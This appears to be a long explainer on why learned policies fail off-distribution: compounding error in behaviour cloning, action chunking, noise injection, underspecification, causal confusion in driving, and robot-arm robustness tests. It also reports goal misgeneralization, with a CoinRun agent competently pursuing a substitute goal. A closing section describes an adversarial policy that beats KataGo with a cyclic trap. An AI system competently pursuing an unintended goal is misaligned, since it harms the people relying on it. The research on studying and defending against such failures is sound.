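Imitating an expert is worse here than doing nothing because the imitator cancels a helpful correction. In the first system, a positive $x$ pushes $y$ below zero, and the term $0.3y$ then pulls $x$ back. The imitator has learned to cancel that term because the expert always did. The expert could do so safely because it also had a response to $x$, which never appeared in the recordings.

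The proof still needs a source for the initial error, because a learner could copy purely linear experts exactly from enough runs. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a first step in which the expert's action must cancel a complicated function of the starting state. The expert cancels it exactly, but the imitator leaves a small remainder that ends up in $x$.

A learner that knew which system it faced could avoid this problem by choosing a suitable $k$. A policy that used $k = -1.2$ at odd steps and $k = 0.95$ at even steps would bring $x$ to zero within two steps in either system, but it would not be simple, because its action would depend on the time as well as the state. In simulations on one of these stable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the learned policy's cost when run rose during training while its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions had larger errors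 at first but eventually did better than all the learned policies. More elaborate policies, including some that generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than plain cloning.

### When the system is unstable without its expert

A broomstick standing on someone's palm is unstable in open loop, because it falls unless the hand keeps moving. For systems of this kind the same paper has a stronger result. Even if the expert stabilises every system in the family, any learning method that has only the expert's recordings will meet some problem where its execution error is at least a constant times

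$$\min\{2^T\varepsilon_n,\ 1\}$$

Errors can grow exponentially even if the learned policy is random or jagged, or uses the whole history of the run. Constants aside, a training error of one in a million reaches the limit of 1 after about 20 steps. The number of state variables in the construction grows slowly with the length of the run: 37 are enough for 50 steps and 61 for 1,000.

The two theorems rule out any general guarantee based only on a low training error and a competent expert. But they are about the worst problem in a specially constructed family, so they don't imply that imitation fails on every unstable machine.

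### Why a choice from a list is easier

With discrete actions, the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert grows at worst with the square of the horizon, and training with the logarithmic loss can remove even that growth under the right conditions. This is consistent with exponential growth in continuous control, because a policy that only chooses whether to press a button can match the expert exactly. In that case $\delta$ is zero, and $a$ has no error to multiply until the policy chooses wrongly.

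When actions are continuous, a learner's actions almost never match the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* illustrates this with a curve-fitting problem. A learner sees the exact values of an unknown function at $n$ random points between 0 and 1, and knows that its slope never exceeds 1. It can predict the function elsewhere to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case a prediction has zero probability of being exactly right. The rate of disagreement $\varepsilon$ is then 1 no matter how much data there is, so the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ becomes $T^2$, which exceeds the largest possible cost, $T$.

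Engineers can turn a continuous action into a choice from a list by rounding it, or quantising it. Many robot models based on language-model architectures do this. The logarithmic loss applies again, but the robot now carries out the rounded action, so the rounding error remains however many demonstrations it learns from. With 256 equal bins for a control that runs from −1 to 1, rounding changes the action by up to 0.004. With a $\delta$ of that size in the equation at the start of this section, the error stays below 0.04 when $a = 0.9$ but reaches about 4.5 after 50 steps when $a = 1.1$.

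*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* therefore requires stable dynamics for its guarantee. Under stable dynamics, the loss from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the policy is also smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that the probabilities it gives to actions change gradually with the state, ignoring very small differences between actions. An ordinary limit on how fast the action changes is not enough, since the paper includes a case in which expert and imitator both satisfy such a limit and the error still compounds exponentially.

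The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn their representative actions from the data. The rounding error may then be small on average over the expert's recordings, but the rounded policy can still break the smoothness condition and perform much worse when deployed. Equal-sized bins work better because they keep the rounding error small for every possible action.

### Acting without looking, and demonstrating with noise

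*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robot engineers already use. In action chunking, the policy receives the state and returns the next several actions. The robot carries out all of them before the policy receives another state, so the policy runs in open loop within each chunk.

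If the system is stable in open loop, a deviation shrinks during each chunk, and the policy has fewer chances to amplify it. Suppose each new decision can at worst triple a deviation, and each step of the chunk then reduces it by a tenth. After eleven steps, the deviation is below its original size. If each decision could multiply the deviation by 30, it would take 33 steps. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, as it does in a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which shows that for long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the training error at any horizon. Their proof also assumes that the policy plans each chunk as if it were controlling some stable system, though that system need not resemble the real one.

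The benefit comes from executing the chunk. A policy that predicts a long sequence but executes only the first action before predicting again is still vulnerable to the problem with the two systems. In a test on a six-dimensional system of that type, all the policies reached a training error of at most one in a million. Errors still grew exponentially when the policy that chose one action at a time was run, and chunking reduced that growth. Zhang and colleagues also tested chunking on a simulated robot arm hanging up a tool. Its success rate rose sharply when it executed a few more actions at a time, then fell again with long chunks.

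Robot arms are often open-loop stable because the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is not open-loop stable, and chunking was disastrous there.

Zhang and colleagues' second remedy is to collect corrections by adding noise to the expert's demonstrations, as DART does. Software adds a small random disturbance to each action before the machine executes it, but records the action the expert intended. A learned policy's errors also affect the system through its actions, so these disturbances push the state in the same directions as the errors would. The directions in which deviations grow fastest also show up most strongly in the data.

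This remedy doesn't need open-loop stability. It needs an expert that keeps the system stable in closed loop, and it needs smooth dynamics and policies, which also limit how large the noise can be. Zhang and colleagues then prove that, measured in squared errors, the error in use is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times(\text{training error})$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Growth in proportion to $T$ replaces exponential growth. The theorem on unstable systems still stands, because it concerns recordings of an undisturbed expert. Simchowitz and colleagues had themselves shown that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. The newer proof requires less, since the noise needs to cover only the directions in which errors can grow appreciably.

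In the proof, half the demonstrations contain no noise. If every demonstration had noise, the data might not cover the path the expert follows without it, because random noise in many dimensions is almost never close to zero. A policy could then fit the data perfectly and still make errors on that path.

On HalfCheetah, injecting noise substantially improved the cloned policy's reward when the noise was large enough. The policy then performed roughly as well as DAgger and DART, which shapes its noise according to the learned policy's errors. The largest noise Zhang and colleagues used there moved each of six controls by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At this noise level, the results were catastrophic when they recorded the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones.

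A run with Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, ends when the figure falls, so the noise had to be smaller. Zhang and colleagues capped the noise at the level where falls had reduced the collected data to 80% of the maximum. Noise injection worked reliably, but DAgger could do worse because it collected data from poor early policies, and DART could do worse because its noise could be too aggressive.

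The expert stays in control while the data is collected, so no half-trained policy has to drive. But the machine must tolerate the disturbances. Zhang and colleagues note that noise of equal size in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, and few drivers would accept random jerks of the wheel in traffic. The stability condition also limits the demonstrations to deviations that the expert can correct. If a disturbance sends the car over a cliff edge, for example, it produces no example of recovery.

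### How much of this appears in robot learning

Action chunking may also help robots for another reason. Human demonstrators act partly on things the policy cannot observe, such as how long they have paused or which of two approaches they chose a few seconds ago. A policy that receives only the last two camera images may not be able to tell what should come next. If it is executing a longer chunk, it doesn't have to choose a new action at that ambiguous moment.

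In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared this explanation with compounding error. Their main test was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. They wrote one expert program that used only information available to the policy, and another with hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements. The policies always predicted 15 actions at a time, and the researchers varied how many the arm executed before the next prediction.

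With 100 demonstrations from the first expert, the arm did best when it executed four actions at a time. Compounding error would explain this, since the expert had no hidden information. With 200 or more demonstrations, executing one action at a time was best, and going from 200 to 1,000 made little further difference. Three rounds of HG-DAgger-style corrections also shifted the best chunk length only slightly.

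The type of expert mattered much more. When the policies learned from a human or from the program with hidden plans, intermediate chunks worked best and single actions often failed. The arm would hover over the table leg, repeating an alignment movement without picking the leg up. The corrections didn't fix this, because they came from an expert with the same hidden plans.

Giving the policy more past images helped. With 200 human demonstrations and the last 16 or 20 images, the best policies executed only one or two actions at a time. In a real task, tipping a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with two images succeeded in 50% of trials when it executed two actions at a time and in 75% when it executed eight. With eight images, the success rates were 90% and 60%, respectively. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 90% and 75% could be chance, but the simulated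 tasks showed the same pattern.

These findings partly conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose tool-hanging policies benefited from chunks even though the expert had no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the tool-hanging policies learned from 100 demonstrations or fewer, and compounding error also mattered in that range in the furniture task. Second, the tool-hanging expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have produced data that no longer matched an expert acting on the current state alone.

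The furniture results are good evidence that compounding error is not the main reason for chunking in manipulation tasks with plenty of data, but weaker evidence about unstable systems. Zeng and colleagues varied the amount of data and added corrections in only one task, and none of their tasks was inherently fast or unpredictable. More demonstrations make $\delta$ smaller, which is enough when $a$ is below 1. A machine like HalfCheetah, which cannot run in open loop, is a harder case.

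It would help to know $a$ in advance. *DRAP* (Ludwig, 2026) estimates a similar quantity from robot demonstrations. It fits a linear model to short stretches of recorded states and actions, then calculates how much a small deviation could grow in one step if the action stayed the same. Ludwig uses the result to decide which parts of a robot model to protect during later training, and does not present it as a proof of stability. The estimate leaves out the policy's reaction to the deviation. In the pair of systems above, that reaction makes a stable system unstable, and the demonstrations contain no deviations in $x$ on which to base an estimate.

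## Why the training data does not settle what a policy does elsewhere

In the pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations, the recordings determine how a policy should respond to $y$ but not how it should respond to $x$. The same problem occurs in ordinary machine learning when a training procedure is underspecified, meaning that it could return many models that score equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. These models may act differently off-distribution, and engineers can't use the score to choose between them. Which model they get depends on the network's architecture, the order of the training examples and the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting parameters and often the order of the examples too.

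### Two steering rules that fit the same data

Suppose a car estimates its offset from the middle of the lane in two ways, with $z_1$ coming from the painted line and $z_2$ from the grass verge on the right. Both are in metres and positive if the car is too far to the right. On every training road the verge runs parallel to the line, so the two estimates always have the same value $z$. The expert's steering action is $-0.5z$, where negative means left. The rules $a = -0.5z_1$ and $a = -0.5z_2$ both reproduce every recorded action.

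Then the car comes to a lay-by, where the verge curves away to the right. The car is 0.4 metres too far right when judged by the line, so the first rule steers left by 0.2. It is 0.4 metres too far left when judged by the verge, so the second rule steers right by 0.2, out of the lane.

Training cannot choose between these rules. Let the policy be $a = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$. On the training roads its mean squared error is

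$$(w_1 + w_2 + 0.5)^2 \times \text{mean}(z^2)$$

which is zero whenever the weights add up to −0.5. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Because the error depends only on the sum, both weights move by the same amount each time, and the difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random starting value. The action at the lay-by is $0.4w_1 - 0.4w_2 = 0.4d$. The starting weights therefore determine it completely, and a million more miles beside parallel verges would not change it. A recording of the expert passing one lay-by would.

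### Networks that differ only in their seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how far such models diverge. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers pixelated the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

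Most of that fall is common to all 50 copies, so the seed explains only a small part of it. D'Amour and colleagues treat the shared fall and the differences between copies separately. If the training data contain a misleading pattern that improves the score, every copy should learn it and show the same defect. Differences between the copies suggest that the data did not determine which behavior a copy would learn.

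Two copies of a classifier can disagree on many individual images even when their averages are close. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings, two copies disagreed on 51% of the pictures on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. A much larger classifier, pre-trained on 300 million images, was more accurate on every test, but two versions of it still disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet pictures.

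The same group trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data, but for a fifth type, one classifier's probabilities were markedly more reliable than the other's. A clinic choosing between them by their test scores would have had no warning of this.

Underspecification can also occur in small models. D'Amour and colleagues also fitted a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so data from that period determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ both give growth of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in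 the first case, and about 1.5% in the second.

Driving policies can also learn different habits from different seeds. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained two policies on the same ten hours of simulated driving. In dense traffic, in an unfamiliar town and weather, one collided with other vehicles more often. The other completed more trips but often stopped, even when there was no danger. Across twelve seeds, they estimated that the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Initializing part of the network with weights pretrained on photographs reduced this variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic.

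### A driver that brakes because the brake light is on

The lay-by recordings contain no evidence against the wrong rule. Other recordings contain some, but so little that a wrong rule still scores well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an imagined case in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

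Such a rule can score well on recorded data. Suppose a recording of 10,000 frames contains 100 braking manoeuvres, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only on the first frame of each manoeuvre and the first frame after it, or 2% of the time. When this policy drives, the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on, so the car never brakes.

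To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a small number printed on the image. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In the Atari game Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower error on held-out data but played worse.

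Wang and colleagues compared driving policies in a realistic driving game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't. But when it drove the car, it covered about half the distance, and people had to intervene more than twice as often. It also had more collisions, though that difference is less certain because the counts varied so much.

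More history can help a policy, as it did in Zeng and colleagues' furniture task, where the past contained real causes of the human demonstrators' actions. But if the expert acts only on its current observation, the past mainly gives the policy a chance to copy the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

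De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to try out the possible explanations. If each of the $n$ input variables may or may not influence the expert, there are $2^n$ possible combinations. They train a single network with random subsets of the variables masked, so that it contains a policy for every combination. They then let it control the machine with different subsets masked, and use the total reward of each run to decide which variables to keep. On MountainCar and Hopper this took tens of runs. The method works best if each input variable represents one separate thing, unlike the pixels of a camera image. It also puts policies that may rely on the wrong variables in control of the machine. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead propose varying the system's starting state, which requires no further answers from the expert.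 They tried this on two simple simulated systems.

### Cars that stop and do not start again

The brake light is an artificial example, but Codevilla and colleagues found a similar confusion in a large driving data set with no misleading signal added. A car waiting at a red light almost always stays still for the next tenth of a second. A policy that receives the car's speed as an input can therefore learn to apply no throttle when the speed is zero. Once the car has stopped, it may not move off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

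The expert was a program with access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians, and it drove in one simulated town. The learner received a camera image, the speed and a command for the next junction. The tests included a second town and two kinds of weather that were not in the training data. These are the results on streets without traffic, in per cent of trips:

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Ran out of time, 10 hours | Ran out of time, 100 hours |
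|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| New weather | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| New town | 66 | 72 | 13 | 8 |
| New town and new weather | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |

In the last row, the policy trained on ten times as much data hit fewer objects but ran out of time on 42% of its trips. The seed could account for part of this difference, since seeds mattered a lot in the same study. But a separate comparison, with four training runs for each amount of data, also found that more data increased the share of trips that failed because the car stood still. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to common situations accumulating faster than rare ones. A hundred hours of city driving contain many more frames of waiting than ten hours do, but not much more variety in the reasons for setting off.

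The policy needs the speed to judge when to accelerate or brake, so removing it from the input would not solve the problem. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to estimate the speed from the image as well as to choose actions. This encourages the network to use visible evidence, such as the color of a traffic light or a clear road ahead. In the new town and weather, success on empty streets rose from 66% to 90%, although some cars still failed to start again after stopping.

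### An agent that runs past the coin

Reinforcement learners, which have no expert to copy, can also learn the wrong rule. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Software generates the levels, so memorising a few of them doesn't help. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

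In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent outside its training distribution but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and needn't correspond to anything stored in the network.

The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But in every training level, running to the right led to the coin, just as the verge always ran parallel to the painted line. Learning from its own mistakes didn't help the agent, because whatever mistakes it made, it never encountered a coin in a different place.

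In a new situation, a policy can fail because it is no longer competent or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the start and exit of a maze never move during training. A policy that has memorised the route gets stuck if the start moves. A policy that has learned to reach the exit's usual location from anywhere still walks there efficiently after the exit moves. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing how probable a policy's path would be for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be for a mechanism following fixed responses. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of over 99.9% that the policy walking to the old exit was goal-directed, and about 7% for the one that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

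Further tests showed that the substitute goal was hard to predict. The training method also learns a value function, an estimate of future reward. In CoinRun this estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached it, leaving the states with the highest estimates. One training run had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin, one in the value function and one in the agent's behaviour. In a maze game, another agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, although the training data gave no reason to prefer colour to shape.

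Langosco and colleagues argue that competence can make a failure more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach harmful states that an incompetent one would not. This is plausible for agents with wide powers, although the failure in their CoinRun experiment was only a missed coin. An incompetent agent can also be dangerous if it controls a fast or heavy machine.

### Robot arms that reach for where the object used to be

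Both kinds of failure appear in recent robot policies. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and returns movements for a robot arm. Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions too small to notice.

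Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change, one at a time. They moved the outside camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced the background textures, degraded the images, and moved objects or added new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | The same without wrist camera | π0 | π0-fast | UniVLA |
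|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 95 | 94 | 86 | 95 |
| Outside camera | 60 | 17 | 16 | 66 | 4 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37 | 44 | 7 | 25 | 50 |
| Wording | 82 | 73 | 61 | 63 | 72 |
| Lighting | 86 | 68 | 80 | 73 | 59 |
| Background | 92 | 93 | 79 | 68 | 80 |
| Image noise | 77 | 51 | 79 | 76 | 25 |
| Objects moved or added | 77 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 34 |

Averaged over all ten models, moving the camera and changing the starting pose each lowered scores by about 60 percentage points. Scores on the original tasks would not have predicted which models would do better after these changes. π0-fast scored lowest of these five on the original tasks but highest with the camera moved. Adding a second camera on the arm's wrist helped a great deal. Unlike the brake light, which made imitation worse, a wrist camera gives a close view of the object, which bears directly on what the arm should do.

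Some failures resemble that of the CoinRun agent. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the robot arm's success rate fell almost to zero, and it usually still picked up the soup. Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, and the arm still made its grasping movement where the object normally stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm followed nearly the same path as before.

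Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore their instructions. This is well supported for OpenVLA-OFT on one group of tasks, where a blank instruction made almost no difference, but it is too strong as a general claim. On the longest tasks, a blank instruction reduced that model's success considerably, and rewording instructions lowered the ten models' success by 25 points on average. Neither drop would have occurred if the models had ignored the text completely.

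### How far broader data and corrections close the gap

One reply is that these policies all learned from narrow data and that wider data would correct them. The coin experiments partly support this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the level.

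But variety in the training data helps only if it separates the goal from whatever always occurs with it. The CoinRun levels already differed in almost every respect except the position of the coin. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within one corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. An engineer who knows which two things always occur together can easily separate them, but the failures described here came from pairs that had never varied separately in training.

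*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin by training further, without reward information, on levels where the coin was elsewhere. This avoids labelling, but the agent still has to encounter the new levels before it can adapt.

Training on corrections can expose some of these pairs without anyone identifying them first. If a policy that relies on the brake light drives towards a pedestrian, DAgger records that the expert would brake even though the light is off, and training on that record pushes the next policy to respond to the pedestrian instead. But de Haan and colleagues report that DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper, to match the reward their own method reached with far fewer. Corrections planned in advance cover only the mistakes that engineers expect. Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the expert's steering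 so that their recordings included recoveries from steering errors, but their cars still failed to start moving.

When a robot fails, its developers can also look for the cause in the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a method that estimates which demonstrations contributed most to a policy's successes and failures, so that developers can use these estimates to choose training data.

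Robot policies have improved since the 2025 tests. In Zhou and colleagues' study, π0.5, a larger model with more varied training data, succeeded in 38% of trials on one group of tasks after the objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. π0.5 still failed completely when the researchers moved the objects far enough. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy succeeded 87.8% of the time across the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. It reports 85.7% for π0.5 on the same changes. The new policy succeeded 96.2% of the time from altered starting poses, while none of the ten models in the 2025 study had managed more than about 50%.

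Broader data does not explain all of this progress, because the new policy lacked the large-scale robot pre-training that several competitors had. Its training method gives more weight to errors that affect the robot's actions. *ΔWAM* states that this method does not by itself solve the problems caused by changes of camera viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene. A high score on seven known changes also does not show how a policy would handle other changes, or an opponent who searches for its weaknesses.

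## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple traps

Go programs can play better than any human and still lose to an opponent that a beginner would beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won 97% of its games at a setting where KataGo is far stronger than the best human players.

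### Groups, liberties and races

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Players then score the points that their stones occupy or enclose, so losing a large group can decide the game.

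When groups surround each other, survival often depends on counting liberties. Suppose a black group and a white group have four liberties each, share none of them, and cannot escape. If Black moves first, Black fills the white group's last liberty while the black group still has one left. If Black plays elsewhere, White gets the first move and wins the race. Black's move elsewhere decides the outcome, even though no stone leaves the board until seven moves later.

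### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. With these alone, KataGo plays roughly like a weak professional.

To play better, it looks ahead with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each visit starts from the current board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. When it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest

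$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions examined so far after move $c$, $p(c)$ is the policy's probability for that move, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after $c$, $N$ is the total number examined after all the moves, and $\alpha$ is a constant. At the opponent's turns, the search uses a similar formula to pick moves that look bad for KataGo. The network evaluates each new position, and the search adds the result to the averages. After a set number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

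The second term directs some visits to moves that the search has rarely tried, but it is smaller for moves to which the policy assigns a low probability. With $\alpha = 1$ and a policy probability of 0.001, the term is 0.1 after 10,000 visits if the search has never tried the move. After nine visits to the move, the term falls to 0.01. If the move's value estimates are no better than those of other moves, the search soon visits the others instead. A saving move can therefore receive few visits when the network fails to detect the danger.

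KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy output to match the moves the search chose, and the value output to predict who won. Wang and colleagues attacked a network released in June 2022 that was trained on about 57 million games. They estimated that with 512 visits per move, it would be rated over 600 points above the top human player, enough to win more than 95% of games.

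### How the adversary learned to win

KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout the attack. The researchers could run it on any position but could not inspect its parameters. They trained a much smaller adversary network, starting from random parameters, on its own moves in games against KataGo. The adversary's search sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy output, so it looked for moves that would work against KataGo in particular.

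A randomly initialized adversary would lose almost every game to full-strength KataGo, so training began against an early version and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Later stages gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary exploited a simpler mistake. Without search, KataGo would pass when it was behind, and the adversary then passed too and won. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247 this way. After its last move before passing, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average lead of about 134 points. Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule against early passes, and this adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But a new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness, and its method became known as the cyclic attack.

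The new adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the original program with 4,096 visits per move, it won 97% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or 10% according to a later estimate.

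The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. It ranked as a novice on a public server, where it played over 2,300 games, and one of the researchers, a novice, also beat it.

### A game lost at move 189

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed the adversary's strategy. In one game the paper follows closely, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. Before move 10 it estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage from that position. At move 20 the adversary started to build a small white group that was as good as dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly near the edges and left the centre to Black.

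From move 74 the adversary gradually surrounded Black's stones in the top left. Those stones formed a connected ring with white stones inside and outside it.

For over 100 moves, Black could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Even someone who had played for a few months might have found the right move. But Black kept playing elsewhere, and after White's move 189, Black could no longer save the ring. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance to recover.

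Black can usually save a ring by connecting it to a safe group, or by capturing some of the surrounding stones or the stones inside it, but each of these takes time. Once White needs fewer moves to fill the ring's liberties than Black needs for any escape, White can answer each attempt and still capture the ring, as in the race with four liberties each.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is usually too late to save the ring.

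This failure involves both an unpredictable learned policy and delayed consequences. David Wu, KataGo's creator, told the researchers that programs like KataGo struggle to judge such rings, which are normally very rare. The position is therefore off-distribution, and the network misjudges it. Black's moves elsewhere are also safe in the short term, because the ring loses no stones on that turn or the next. By the time the capture is close enough to be obvious, Black can no longer prevent it if its opponent plays correctly. The adversary sometimes makes mistakes. In four of ten games that it lost, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let Black save it.

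To test whether the ring was responsible, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone in a real game position. This broke the ring but altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the safety of any group or the best next moves. The evaluations of many KataGo networks still changed dramatically.

Wu suspects that the network learned a way to count liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a loop. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, he points out that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large ring. If he is right, ordinary games too rarely showed a difference between the correct rule and the faulty one, just as roads with parallel verges could not show a difference between the two steering rules.

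### Why more search does not remove the trap

Search could make up for the network's error if KataGo followed every line of play far enough to reach the capture. But most lines in the tree stop earlier, at positions where the network still estimates a high chance of winning. These wrong estimates enter the average $\bar V(c)$ and can outweigh the few lines that reach the capture.

Wang and colleagues measured how much search it took to correct specific mistakes. They chose ten positions, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won a game it lost with 1,600 visits per move. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. More search helps, although these games came from an older adversary that had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits.

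An adversary trained against deeper search sets traps that become inescapable more moves before the capture. In 25 wins by each adversary, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture against the older adversary, and 8.4 moves before it against the fully trained one, which faced KataGo at ten million visits. Two more moves can make a large difference, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

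### Playing the trap by hand

The adversary also sometimes beat programs it had never trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Pelrine did much better by studying the adversary's games and then playing the trap without a computer's help. The player builds a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the program's ring of stones in turn, and makes the ring's capture certain before the program defends it. The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

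Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the research group. Pelrine also beat the program after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo and Leela Zero lost to the same method at 100,000 visits per move. Other people later used the method against several more programs.

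### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a recent network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the trap when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

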